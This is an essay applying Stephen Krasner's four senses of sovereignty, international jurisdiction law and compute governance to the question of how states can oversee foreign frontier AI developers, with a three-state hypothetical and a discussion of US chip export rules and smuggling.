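# Krasner's Four Senses of Sovereignty and the Oversight of Foreign Frontier AI Developers

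## Krasner's four senses of sovereignty and how frontier AI crosses borders

Sovereignty ordinarily means a state's final authority over its own territory. Lawyers, diplomats and political scientists also use the word for several other things, and they often switch between meanings without noticing. Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford University who ran the US State Department's policy planning staff from 2005 to 2007, distinguished four senses of the word. A state can have sovereignty in one sense and lack it in another, and he argued that most states fall short on at least one.

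Krasner's scheme is useful for a problem he was not writing about, the oversight of foreign frontier AI developers. These are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier developer may have its headquarters in one country, its chips in a second, copies of its model in several more and customers nearly everywhere. A government that worries about what the model can do has to work out which of these it can reach. Whether that government "has sovereignty" over the matter depends on which kind of sovereignty is meant.

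### The four senses

Krasner made the argument at book length in *Sovereignty* (1999) and gave short definitions in an article, *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001).

Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, including goods, money, people, ideas and diseases. A government loses some of this control when capital flows in and out so freely that its central bank can no longer run an effective monetary policy. People who claim that globalisation is eroding sovereignty usually mean this kind.

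Domestic sovereignty concerns how public authority is organised within a state and how far it controls what happens there. This was the main concern of the classic theorists, Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes. Both wrote while religious wars were tearing their countries apart, and the France of Bodin's day had little domestic sovereignty. They wanted a single, highly centralised authority against which nobody had a right to revolt. Krasner remarks that no state has ever put their vision into practice, and that centralised states have not been the orderly ones. A federation can have a high degree of domestic sovereignty.

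Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside actors from authority within a state's territory. Greece lost much of it after a disastrous war with Turkey in 1897. Unable to pay its debts, it accepted a commission with one member from each major power, which took absolute control of the revenues that serviced the debt, including those from the state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards. Krasner considers the name, which comes from the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, a mistake. Under that peace the Swedish crown received its new German lands as fiefs of the Holy Roman Empire, so the peace did not create a world of self-contained states. The principle of non-intervention came more than a century later, from the jurists Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff. Krasner therefore switches to the term "Vattelian" in the 2001 article, though the older label is still in use.

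International legal sovereignty means that other states recognise a state as a legal equal that can make agreements with them. Taiwan, for example, has an effective government, a rich economy and no foreign power directing its institutions, but few states recognise it, and the United States deals with it through a nominally private institute that does the work of an embassy.

### Authority and control

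The four senses rest on a simpler distinction between authority, which is a recognised right to act, and control, which is the ability to act. A customs service, for example, has undisputed authority to stop every smuggler but stops only some of them.

Interdependence sovereignty concerns only control. Krasner states that globalisation has led people to question how well states manage their borders, but no one has challenged their right to do so. Westphalian and international legal sovereignty are mainly about authority, the first about who may give orders in a territory and the second about whom other governments accept as its representative. Domestic sovereignty involves both authority and control, since a government needs institutions that people accept and that work.

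A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another, which explains some cases that otherwise look odd. Zaire in the 1990s had a seat at the United Nations but a government that could not control the country, so it had recognition without domestic sovereignty. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet its Westphalian sovereignty was intact for as long as no outsider tried to shape its internal authority. The eastern European states of the Cold War had full recognition but very little autonomy; for a time Poland's minister of defence was a marshal of the Soviet army. The members of the European Union used their international legal sovereignty, the capacity to sign treaties, to give away part of their Westphalian sovereignty to common institutions such as the European Court of Justice.

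The senses are separable but not fully independent. Krasner points out that a state that cannot keep illegal drugs from crossing its border will probably have trouble controlling their use inside it. A loss of interdependence sovereignty therefore tends to lead to a loss of domestic sovereignty, at least of control. The reverse need not hold, since a government that runs its provinces badly may still run its ports well.

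### Organised hypocrisy and the four ways of compromise

States still endorse the rule against outside interference, though they have often broken it. Krasner calls the persistence of norms that rulers often break organised hypocrisy, a phrase he took from Nils Brunsson, who studied how organisations talk, decide and act. Krasner gives two reasons for it. Rulers endorse principles that contradict each other, such as non-intervention and universal human rights, and must breach one to honour the other. And when a principle conflicts with power or interest, rulers usually follow their interests, since no higher authority can stop them.

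In the 1999 book, Krasner found that political leaders have usually honoured international legal sovereignty but treated Westphalian sovereignty much more provisionally. In *Sharing Sovereignty*, a later article on failed states, he added that the basic rules of sovereignty have often been violated in practice but rarely challenged in principle.

He sorts the breaches of Westphalian sovereignty into four types, using two questions.

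| Way of compromise | Does it leave anyone worse off? | Does each side's conduct depend on the other's? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | No | No |
| Contract | No | Yes |
| Coercion | Yes | Yes |
| Imposition | Yes | No |

In a convention, rulers promise to keep to certain standards whatever the other signatories do, and they open their domestic practices to outside scrutiny. The European Convention on Human Rights is the most intrusive example. Individuals can bring complaints under it, its court can bind national authorities, and decisions under it led Belgium and Germany to change their detention practices. Other conventions have no such means of enforcement, so governments can sign them with little consequence. The number of conventions a country has ratified is therefore a poor guide to its conduct. By September 1987, the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of 22 United Nations human rights instruments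 and the United States had ratified six.

A contract is an exchange. In 1881, for example, the Ottoman Empire, close to default, let its foreign creditors set up their own administration to collect some of its taxes; by 1912 that body had more than eight thousand employees. Borrowers entered such deals more or less willingly, because lenders charge less when they have some control over the borrower's revenue. The International Monetary Fund's loan conditions are the modern version. Such contracts compromise Westphalian sovereignty but not international legal sovereignty, since only a recognised state can sign them.

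Coercion removes the status quo as an option. From 1962 to 1994 the United Nations authorised sanctions against South Africa, whose government could no longer have both apartheid and normal trade. Krasner also counts "go it alone" power, an idea he takes from the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, as coercion. The stronger party changes the circumstances by its own action, without threatening anybody, so that the weaker party does better by signing than by refusing but still ends up worse off than before. Imposition is at the far end of the same scale, where the weaker party has no real option to refuse. In 1832 Britain, France and Russia decided that the new Greek state would be a monarchy and chose its king, the under-age second son of the King of Bavaria.

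Krasner concedes that he picked many of his cases because they were violations, so they can show that breaches happen but not how common they are. To address this, he examined the major peace settlements from Westphalia to Dayton, a set he had not selected for violations, and found violations in every one. These settlements are better evidence, but they come from the ends of wars, when victors write the terms, so we can learn little from them about ordinary years.

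Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, a review essay on Krasner's book and two others, objects that counting compliance misses how norms of sovereignty define what a state is and who may act as one. A rule of chess still defines the game even if players sometimes cheat. Krasner's own finding that rulers mostly follow the rule on recognition gives the objection some support. In the oversight of companies, a frequently broken norm against foreign interference can still affect which requests look normal and which provoke a protest.

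### Who may make rules, and who may enforce them

Krasner describes what states do, while the international law of jurisdiction covers what they may do to people and property outside their borders. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States, published in 2018, is a convenient statement of that law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes Restatements to set out existing law as numbered rules. They are not legislation, but courts often rely on them. Dodge (2018), in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, answers the suspicion that this one merely reflects American preferences. He was one of the three scholars who drafted its rules on jurisdiction, and he reports that a judge of the International Court of Justice, a former British government legal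 adviser and a panel of foreign academics and lawyers helped vet it.

*The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives the definitions of the three powers that the drafters separate. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, as when a parliament passes a statute about foreign companies. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use power to compel compliance, as when a police officer seizes a server.

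The gap between the first and the third is old. In 1926 a French steamer, the Lotus, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when he came ashore, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. The judges added that this rule does not by itself prevent a state from dealing at home with things that happened abroad. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, report that the limit on acting in another state's territory still stands, and that enforcement "remains strictly territorial". The law on rule-making has become stricter than the Lotus judges suggested, and a state now needs a genuine connection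 with whatever it wants to regulate.

Four kinds of connection matter most here, and the free H2O law casebooks print the short wording of each beside a case. Territory and effects appear with *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, nationality with *United States v. Walczak*, and the protective principle with *United States v. Campbell*.

The territorial principle allows a state to make law for people, property and conduct within its territory. A data centre is property, so the state where it stands has the clearest claim to regulate it. The effects principle allows a state to regulate conduct anywhere that has a substantial effect within its territory. American courts developed this principle in competition cases. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurance companies in Britain whose dealings hurt insurers in the United States, even though British regulators already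 supervised those companies.

The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own nationals, companies included, wherever they act. A developer's home state can therefore pass rules for what the company does in a rented data centre on another continent. The protective principle is narrower than its name suggests. It covers acts abroad by foreigners that they direct against a state's security or against a few other fundamental interests, and the Restatement's examples include espionage, counterfeiting of the state's currency and the falsification of official documents. Stealing secrets fits easily. A careless product launch in another country, however dangerous, does not obviously fit, because nobody aimed it at the state that wants to object. (There are two further bases: harm to a state's own nationals abroad, and universal jurisdiction over certain grave offences.)

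These connections overlap, so several states can hold valid and conflicting claims over the same act. Under the previous Restatement, of 1987, even a state with a good connection had to refrain from exercising jurisdiction if doing so would be unreasonable in view of other states' interests. The new Restatement drops this as a rule of international law and keeps it only as a guide for American judges interpreting statutes. According to Dodge, state practice does not support any duty to weigh interests case by case. Ryngaert agrees about the practice, having found only two decisions in many years of looking, one German and one American. But he thinks broader principles, such as proportionality and the ban on abusing a right, can still restrain a state that overreaches. He also objects that the new Restatement seems to treat any territorial link as genuine, even though some are very weak, and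 this objection matters more for digital services. He asks whether a foreign transaction should fall under American law merely because a dollar payment cleared through an American bank account. One could ask the same about a country whose only link with an AI model is a server that passes requests along.

Courts have the loosest limits. Apart from immunities, such as those that protect foreign states from suit, Dodge and colleagues find no customary rule that limits who can be sued in a country's courts. France lets its citizens sue foreigners in French courts, and some American courts accept a case because the defendant was handed the court papers during a brief visit. Other governments dislike these practices but do not call them illegal. Instead, they decline to enforce the resulting judgments. A court can thus rule against a company that has nothing in the country, but the winner will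 be unable to enforce the judgment.

Geography matters for enforcement because no state may enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. This rule is Westphalian sovereignty in legal form, but it can be hard to decide where an act of enforcement takes place. American prosecutors, for example, served a warrant on Microsoft in the United States for emails that it stored in Ireland but that its staff could retrieve from the United States. Congress changed the statute before the Supreme Court could rule. None of the foreign governments that filed briefs, including Ireland, described the warrant as enforcement abroad, and Dodge considers this close to conclusive. If he is right, a state that can put pressure on a person within its borders may obtain things far outside them. Silence in one set of court filings is fairly weak evidence of a rule, though Dodge also notes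 that American orders of this kind have drawn few of the protests that a real violation of territory would provoke.

### Where a frontier model touches the world

A frontier model has no single location, so the search for a connection has to start with its parts.

The first is the developer's offices and staff. Engineers there design the model, executives decide when to release it, and the records of tests and incidents usually sit on company systems that those people can open. The second is the training site. A model starts as a long list of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The training program gives it a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then usually train the model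 further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and because the chips must constantly exchange results, developers tend to put them in one large site or in a few with fast links between them. The hardware that provides this computing capacity, or compute, is bulky, expensive, hard to hide and slow to move, and it uses a lot of electricity.

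Once training ends, the model's weights are a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can carry across a border in about thirteen minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so weights can be stolen without anything going missing. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot recall those copies afterwards. Others keep their weights secret, and the number of copies then depends on where they choose to serve their customers from.

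Serving sites are the data centres where a finished model answers requests. Each needs its own copy of the weights, loaded onto far fewer chips than training took. A user in Nairobi can send a question to a data centre in Finland and get an answer within seconds, without holding the weights. As long as users can reach the model only through such a service, the developer can record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Developers can also work remotely, renting chips in another country and logging in to run a whole training project there. The company that runs the data centre, the operator, may come from a third country.

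Finally, a model's users and the people harmed by its use may be different people in different places. Someone in one country can use a model hosted in a second country to break into a hospital's computers in a third, where the developer has never sold anything.

These points of contact also follow a rough order in time. While the developer is designing and training the model, it touches perhaps two or three countries. Once it has users, it touches most of the world, and harm can occur anywhere. Many states therefore have a genuine connection and can write rules, mostly on the basis of effects they feel late. Very few have the chips or the engineers in their territory while the important decisions are still open, and under the law only those states can compel compliance, unless they consent to share that power.

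A state that wants a say over a foreign developer therefore has two possible sources of influence. One is regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skill, legal powers and sanctions a regulator needs to examine a developer and make it comply. The other is territorial jurisdiction over compute, the right to inspect, restrict or switch off machines because they are on the state's territory. A state can have one without the other. A small country with cheap power may host an enormous data centre but employ nobody who could tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, while a country with a large market may employ excellent examiners but have none of the relevant chips. The dispute is over whether enough regulatory capacity can make up for having no jurisdiction over compute.

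## What the four senses mean for overseeing a foreign developer

Governments already discuss AI in terms of sovereignty, mostly to explain why they want their own data centres and language models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) classifies this talk by Krasner's four senses. This classification is a useful starting point, though supervising someone else's model differs from building one's own.

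### How governments and vendors use the word

In AI policy, interdependence sovereignty has mostly come to mean control over data that crosses the border. Yew and colleagues trace this use to a 2010 Chinese government white paper on the internet. They find the same logic in European plans for "sovereign clouds" that keep data inside the European Union, and in South Korea's investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for sending Korean users' data abroad. Domestic sovereignty has come to mean control over data and infrastructure at home, as well as economic security. Groups other than states can claim it too. Indigenous nations in Canada, for example, have asserted ownership and control of their own data against the federal government.

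For AI, Westphalian sovereignty means excluding foreign models and the values that come with them. GPT-4, from the American developer OpenAI, described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan. This contradicted the South Korean government's position and prompted Korean efforts to build national models. International legal sovereignty means building alliances. For instance, Singapore and Rwanda wrote a guide to AI policy for small states through a forum of 108 countries.

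The sorting is loose in places. National computing infrastructure appears under three of the four headings. Canada's programme is listed under interdependence sovereignty and, as a signal of national standing, under international legal sovereignty, while African plans are listed under Westphalian sovereignty. This overlap may reflect how people talk about sovereignty. A minister opening a data centre can claim all three kinds in one speech, but the data centre doesn't necessarily provide them.

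For the companies' side, Yew and colleagues read blog posts that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, tagged "sovereign" between 2019 and December 2025, along with material from cloud companies and model developers. This material is good evidence of what vendors promise, but it provides almost no evidence of how anyone supervises a developer. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A country could fully meet that definition and still have no say over a foreign model that half its population uses.

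*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives a definition that is closer to oversight. It says a country has sovereign AI if it can make the AI systems that matter most to it follow its laws and serve the public interest, and still runs enough of the data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls itself. But this definition still treats governing other people's systems and running one's own as a single capability.

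*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. The institution is the claim, which states make and defend together, that only they hold final political authority. The practice is what governments manage to do from day to day, often with the help of companies. States therefore seek sovereignty over AI, by regulating it, and sovereignty through AI, by using it to govern. The European Union does both when it regulates American technology companies and hires them to help build its sovereign cloud. The paper draws on the idea of "hybrid sovereignty", under which sovereign power can have private as well as public sources, so a state does not become less sovereign by working with companies.

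That claim is less reassuring for supervision than for cloud services or rubbish collection, where it may be right. A regulator that relies on private expertise may be relying on the company it is examining, and if it can run only the tests that the company supplies, it will mostly learn what the company already knows.

### Four tests for oversight

To be useful here, each of Krasner's senses must become a question we can answer about a particular government and developer.

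To exercise domestic sovereignty over a foreign developer, a state must be able to examine and penalise it. This takes a legal power to demand records and test models, staff who understand what they receive, and a sanction severe enough that the developer would rather comply. The oil industry showed that formal rights are not enough. In the 1970s, new kinds of contract gave oil-producing countries ownership and control on paper, but their governments still knew too little about the companies' operations to scrutinise them. Yew and colleagues quote the verdict that such countries might never exercise more than "token authority". Training programmes did not necessarily help, since British oil companies taught local workers how to be more productive rather than how to run an oil company. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and Yew and colleagues suspect a similar pattern,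 in which people learn to work with one vendor's products. That training would not necessarily equip them to examine a frontier model.

Interdependence sovereignty here depends on whether the state can control chips, model weights and access to models at its border. Each needs a different kind of control, because chips are shipped as physical goods, weights are transferred as files, and access consists of queries sent abroad and answers returned. A customs service that controls chips well may be unable to control weights or access. Personal data, which dominates the policy discussion, matters less here because keeping citizens' data in the country does not change what a model can do.

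Westphalian sovereignty concerns whether an outside government or firm can overrule the state. Firms are harder to judge because a company that declines to sell something is normally just using its freedom, and Krasner's definition covers outside authority, not every kind of outside influence. A company's choice starts to look like overruling when it settles a question that the government had meant to decide. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Apple and Google designed their phones' tracing system so that health authorities could not build central databases of infections. Britain and Germany accepted these terms after struggling to make their own apps work, while France refused and built a separate app. Nobody forced Britain or Germany to accept, but two foreign companies had decided which options would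 work well on a phone.

The test for international legal sovereignty is whether the state can bind other states by agreement. Recognition lets a government sign agreements, but the government also needs something that other states want. A technology company cannot take a government's place in making these agreements, however large it grows. Srivastava and Bullock point out that although such firms are richer than most states, none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty.

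### One developer and three states

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in State C, the home state. Its engineers log in from there to train a new model in a large data centre in State A, the host state. The same data centre later serves the model to customers, many of whom live in State B, a market state with a skilled AI regulator but no compute. To keep things simple, the data centre's operator also comes from C. B's regulator suspects that the model can help people break into the control systems of water utilities.

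**State A** has building, tax and energy inspectors but nobody who examines AI models. Its officers can enter the site, count the chips, read the electricity meter and ask the operator's local managers who is renting the machines. They might infer from weeks of steady heavy use that a large training run is under way, but they can't tell from the racks whether the model is learning to attack water utilities. The developer's test results are stored on company systems in C, and the operator may not know what its customer is doing.

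A can nonetheless cut the power. That stops the work at once, and may end it for good if spare chips are scarce. If they aren't, the developer can load a saved copy of the weights at another site and carry on. A's customs officers can hold a shipment of chips at the border, but they are unlikely to be able to pick the weights out of encrypted traffic. The only dependable way to keep the weights from leaving over the network would be to cut the whole site's connection.

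A does worse on the Westphalian test than the data centre's location in A would suggest. C can order both companies, at their headquarters, to change what they do with machines in A. If Dodge is right about the emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, such an order need not count as enforcement on A's territory. A's Westphalian sovereignty could then be legally intact while C decides what happens inside the data centre. The companies also have some power themselves. Yew and colleagues note that cloud providers can cut off a client's service, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025. If A's own ministries rely on the data centre, its government may hesitate to confront the companies.

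State B can learn a good deal about the model from its own territory. Its examiners can put thousands of questions to the released model, through the same service customers use, and see whether it gives usable help with an attack. B can also require the developer to file its own test results as a condition of selling in B. But unless the developer cooperates, B can't easily check that the file is complete or examine the model before release.

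B can fine the developer if it has assets or a subsidiary within B's reach, and B can order network companies to block the service. Most people will then stop using it, but a determined minority will get around the block. The block also doesn't stop an attacker in a fourth country from using the model against B's water supply. If the developer publishes the weights, B's border control becomes almost useless once someone inside the country has downloaded a copy.

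No foreign government can repeal B's ban, so B keeps its Westphalian sovereignty in the strict sense. But C might threaten B with tariffs unless it lifts the ban, which Krasner would call coercion. B may best use its international legal sovereignty to bargain with A, so that A lets B's examiners into the data centre in return for their findings. Krasner would call this a contract, since A would be using one kind of sovereignty to give up part of another. The bargain would give A expertise and B access, which they now lack, but the records in C would remain out of reach of both.

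**State C** is the only one of the three that can compel the people who make the decisions. It can demand training plans, internal tests and incident records, and question engineers under threat of penalty. Under the nationality principle, it can forbid the company to train or release the model even if the machines are in A. It can't send its police into A's data centre, but it seldom needs to if the executives live in C. If the operator came from a fourth country, C would lose its direct power over the site but keep its power over the developer.

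C's weak point could well be domestic sovereignty. Hosting the headquarters brings tax revenue and lobbyists, but C would still need a statute and a staff of examiners to oversee the company, and a government that wants its national company to win may prefer not to scrutinize it closely. C can already order most of what the other two states would ask for in a treaty, so it has the least to gain from one and is the least likely to sign, even though its signature is the one they need most.

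| State | What it can find out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A (host) | That a large training run is probably under way, who rents the chips and how much power they use | Work at this site, until the developer moves it elsewhere |
| B (market) | What the released model does under test, and whatever records the developer files to keep its customers | Open sale and most ordinary use inside B |
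| C (home) | Training plans, internal tests and incident records, if it has the law and the staff to ask for them | Training and release by the company anywhere, but not the use of copies already published or stolen |

These results depend on how the example is set up. A could hire examiners, and B would have less leverage over the developer if the developer had few customers there. The mismatch between the two columns is harder to remove. A can stop a training run but has no means of judging it, while B could judge the model but sees it only after release.

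### Is this sovereignty, or only power?

Two of the four tests mostly measure what a state is able to do, and some scholars think that ability should not be called sovereignty. In his review, Philpott does not accept interdependence sovereignty as sovereignty because it involves "mere power, not constitutional authority". He does not extend this objection to domestic sovereignty, which he describes as the most traditional meaning of the word, and he considers Krasner's typology as thorough and useful as any on offer.

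But his reasoning can be taken further. If control over a border is only power, then so is control over what happens inland, and domestic sovereignty would be only the accepted right to govern. Roberts comes close to this wider position on digital technology. He thinks digital sovereignty should mean authority, or legitimate control, and that legitimacy needs some form of public consent. He calls the large technology companies "quasi-sovereigns" because they have a great deal of control over AI but little consent from the people it affects.

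If the wider objection is right, B's excellent regulator makes B competent or influential but no more sovereign, and a state that lost all its examiners would be as sovereign as before. Some theorists also hold that sovereignty is all or nothing. Philpott reports Alan James's view that no state can be, say, 57 per cent sovereign. Regulatory capacity does come in degrees, since a regulator can hire another examiner or lose its best one, so on James's view it cannot be the same thing as sovereignty.

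The objection is right that control alone does not amount to sovereignty. If it did, a thief who copied a model's weights would gain some sovereignty over the model, and a developer would gain some every time it closed a customer's account.

On interdependence sovereignty, the best reply is to concede the point. Control over chips and weights at the border is worth measuring whatever one calls it, and Krasner himself later dropped the separate category. *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again* (2013) lists only three attributes of a sovereign state and puts the effective regulation of activities "within and across its borders" under domestic sovereignty.

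Domestic sovereignty is worth defending, because authority over a territory does not survive long without some control. Lake (2003), in *The New Sovereignty in International Relations*, holds that a command that works purely by threat is not authoritative, but also that internal sovereignty requires effective control of the territory. Without that control, he argues, there is no ultimate authority and so no sovereign. Philpott concedes something similar in a line that *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025) quotes: "If sovereignty is not mere power, neither is it mere legitimacy." Control also depends on authority. Keohane (2010), in the essay *Stephen Krasner*, observes that power without authority takes a lot of resources to exercise and is difficult to sustain.

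Lake also offers a way to measure authority. An authority's strength is the largest gap between what it commands and what the other party wants at which that party still complies voluntarily. The authority may have coercive power, as long as it doesn't have to use it. If B's regulator asks the developer for test results that the company was about to publish anyway, compliance doesn't show whether B has authority. But if the developer delays a profitable release for three months because B's examiners found a fault, without waiting for a fine or a court order, B has considerable authority over it. On this measure, authority comes in degrees, contrary to James.

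Abraham Newman, a political scientist who studied the regulation of personal data, argues that regulatory capacity can produce authority of this kind. As Keohane reports the argument, capacity, together with networks among regulators who have it, creates a form of authority that differs from both coercion and persuasion. A frontier developer's engineers may come to accept a regulator's findings because the regulator has been right before, and other governments may act on those findings instead of repeating the work. But personal data is only one field, so Newman's case makes it plausible that capacity can grow into authority without showing that it usually does.

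Regulatory capacity alone still isn't sovereignty. A private laboratory might employ better examiners than any ministry and have no right to give anyone orders. *Sovereign AI* (2025) states the conventional view that only governments have the formal authority to enforce rules in this area. Capacity counts towards sovereignty when it belongs to a government that already has a recognised right to make the rule in question. B has that right over the sale of models to people on its territory, so its examiners are part of its domestic sovereignty there. Without them, B's authority over the developer would be about as empty as that of the oil states.

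The same examiners have the skill to examine A's data centre, but they have no authority there and need A's consent to enter. Hiring more of them would not change that. A has undisputed authority over the building, but it would need to borrow or train similar examiners before it could use that authority competently.

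## The case that control of chips and data centres comes first

State B had excellent examiners but no compute, and it could do little about the model until after release. Some writers on AI policy conclude that a government should secure control of the machines that train and run models before it worries about examiners. They usually start from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. The report makes a weaker claim than the view that grew out of it. It calls compute "a particularly effective point of intervention", but it also says that governing compute is not the whole story, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of their proposals would be desirable.

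Advocates of starting with chips and data centres argue that a regulator must act during training to prevent the worst harms, because a finished model is hard to police. One copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, and thieves can take the weights and run them elsewhere. A harmful output, such as the design of a pathogen, can spread far from the computer that produced it. Some risks arise before release, when a company uses a new model on its own systems. Acting during training means controlling an input, which could be data, algorithms, compute or skilled people. Frontier developers depend heavily on compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years.

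### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes so much equipment. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Nvidia's systems hold eight of these chips and draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. A large data centre can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars, and its builders have to apply for permits and electricity. An algorithm, by contrast, may be a few pages of code on a laptop. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal which model is inside, and most large data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

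Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one customer's work is also unavailable to others. Data and algorithms can be secret until somebody publishes them, but after that anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The same is true of model weights once they leak. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

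Compute can be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Legislators can then attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Talent is much harder to measure, since citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher will invent next. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government may control people.

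The fourth property is that very few firms make the hardware. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. New suppliers need years and billions of dollars to enter the market. Data, by contrast, comes from too many sources for any government to control them all.

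Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The report's ratings are judgements, not measurements, but their overall ranking is hard to dispute. The argument's assumption that dangerous models will keep needing large clusters is more open to challenge. The report itself lists three ways they might not. Better algorithms could produce the same ability with fewer chips, small specialised models could be dangerous in one field, and developers could learn to spread training over many small sites. Each would weaken control through hardware without making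 any other input easier to control.

### Governing through the building

The properties of compute don't determine which government should use them. One candidate is the state where the data centre is located, which has ordinary territorial jurisdiction over the site.

A host state's influence over a data centre starts before construction. A developer or operator needs land, planning permission and a grid connection large enough for a small city, and the host can attach conditions to each. It could require the operator to admit inspectors, to report any customer who rents more than a certain number of chips, or to install a way to shut the site down quickly. Once the site is running, officials can inspect it, ration its electricity, fine the operator or, in an extreme case, seize the machines.

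A host country's bargaining position improves once a data centre is built. Before construction, the company can take its project to another country, so the host has reason to ask for little. Afterwards, the company has billions of dollars in a building it can't move, and the host can ask for more. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied foreign investment in mines and oil fields, called this the obsolescing bargain. The shift helps hosts less with data centres than with mines, because AI chips age within a few years. Unlike the copper in a seized mine, the hardware in a seized data centre loses value every month, and the host would depend on foreign companies for spare parts and replacements.

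It is hard to find a government that has used these powers to supervise a frontier model, so for now the case for the host state rests mostly on what any state can do with property in its territory.

### Governing through the supply of chips

The other candidate is the state that controls the supply of chips. It can set terms for hardware that will sit in another state's territory, and the United States does so through export licences. Ordinary export controls apply to goods that leave the country, but factories abroad, mainly in Taiwan, make almost all advanced AI chips and can sell them to other countries without sending them through the United States. To control those sales, the United States uses foreign direct product rules, which cover goods made abroad with American technology. The steps below follow the rule for advanced computing in *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)*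 (2024), a table from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports.

1. Check the technology. The rule can apply if someone made the item directly with certain kinds of technology or software that are already subject to US export law.
2. If they didn't, check the factory. The rule can also apply if the plant, or a major component of it, is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.
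3. Check the item. It has to be a chip, computer or component in certain categories of the US control list, or the technology for making one.
4. Check the destination. In August 2024 the rule covered items that the seller knew were bound for three groups of countries, with exceptions for some partners. It also covered items that would go into equipment for a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

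If the answers meet the rule's criteria, the item is subject to US export law, but its sale isn't automatically banned. BIS's regulation, *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, directs the seller to determine separately whether the sale needs a licence and whether an exception applies.

Suppose a Taiwanese plant tests an advanced chip on a machine built with listed American technology, and a dealer in a third country wants to sell the chip to a company in Shanghai. The dealer may need permission from Washington, even though the chip's only link with the United States is the testing machine. That link is weaker than territory or nationality. Ryngaert questions whether a link as slight as a dollar payment should be enough, and the same doubt applies here.

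The United States can enforce the rule without sending officers to Taiwan because chipmakers need American tools and software, and a plant that ignored the rule would risk losing them. BIS has used the same method repeatedly. In December 2024 it added rules to limit advanced chip production in certain countries, along with controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A November 2026 rule covers data centres abroad that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

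In Krasner's terms, a licence can be a contract, in which a host country that wants chips accepts American conditions on who may use them. The licence becomes coercion when the supplier threatens a country that has already built its economy around those chips.

Smugglers have shown that chips are less excludable than the theory suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the amount smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips, counted in units of one H100. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records point the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate of more than 450,000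 advanced chips in those two years. American officials are now interested in ways to check where a chip physically is, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assesses. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

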